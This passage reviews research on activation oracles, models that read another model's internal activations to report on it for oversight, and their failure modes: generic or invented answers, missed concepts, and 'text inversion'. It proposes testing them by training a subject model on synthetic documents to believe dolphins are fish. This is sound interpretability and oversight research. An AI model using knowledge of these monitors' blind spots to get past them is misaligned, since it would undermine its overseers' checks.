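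Newer oracles receive more information. *Building Better Activation Oracles* proposes giving the oracle activations from several layers and positions, and training it on text that the subject model wrote. The oracle in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) receives activations from every layer of Qwen3.6 27B. It is trained mainly to answer questions about the user and predict surrounding text, with some training to predict the model's answers and next reasoning steps.

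The oracles' answers are still often hard to use. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a safety test in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. Asking the oracle the same question several times and keeping only answers that recur often enough can reduce invented answers. The answers can also omit concepts that the activations contain, so a model may represent dolphins as mammals even if the oracle's answer doesn't mention it.

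An oracle may also answer from its own knowledge instead of the subject model's. Suppose it receives the subject's activations for a sentence about a dolphin, and someone asks what class the animal belongs to. The oracle could recover the word "dolphin" from the activations and correctly answer "mammal" even if the subject had no representation of mammals. *Building Better Activation Oracles* calls this problem text inversion. It is especially hard to notice when the oracle is a copy of the subject, because the two have nearly the same knowledge.

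*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested whether decoders need the subject model's activations. On some tasks, a model that received only the original input text did as well as a decoder that received the activations. High scores on those tasks are therefore not evidence that a decoder gets information from the activations beyond what the input text provides.

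A better test uses a fact on which the oracle and the subject differ. Researchers could train the subject on synthetic documents until it believes that dolphins are fish, without training the oracle on them. They would then give the oracle the subject's activations from a sentence that mentions dolphins but not their class. If the oracle answered "fish", the information would almost certainly have come from the subject. If it answered "mammal", the oracle might be using its own knowledge, or the subject might not have activated its belief while reading that sentence. The experiments by Karvonen and colleagues are the best evidence so far that oracles can pass this kind of test, because the oracles recovered information that was in neither the input text nor their training data.
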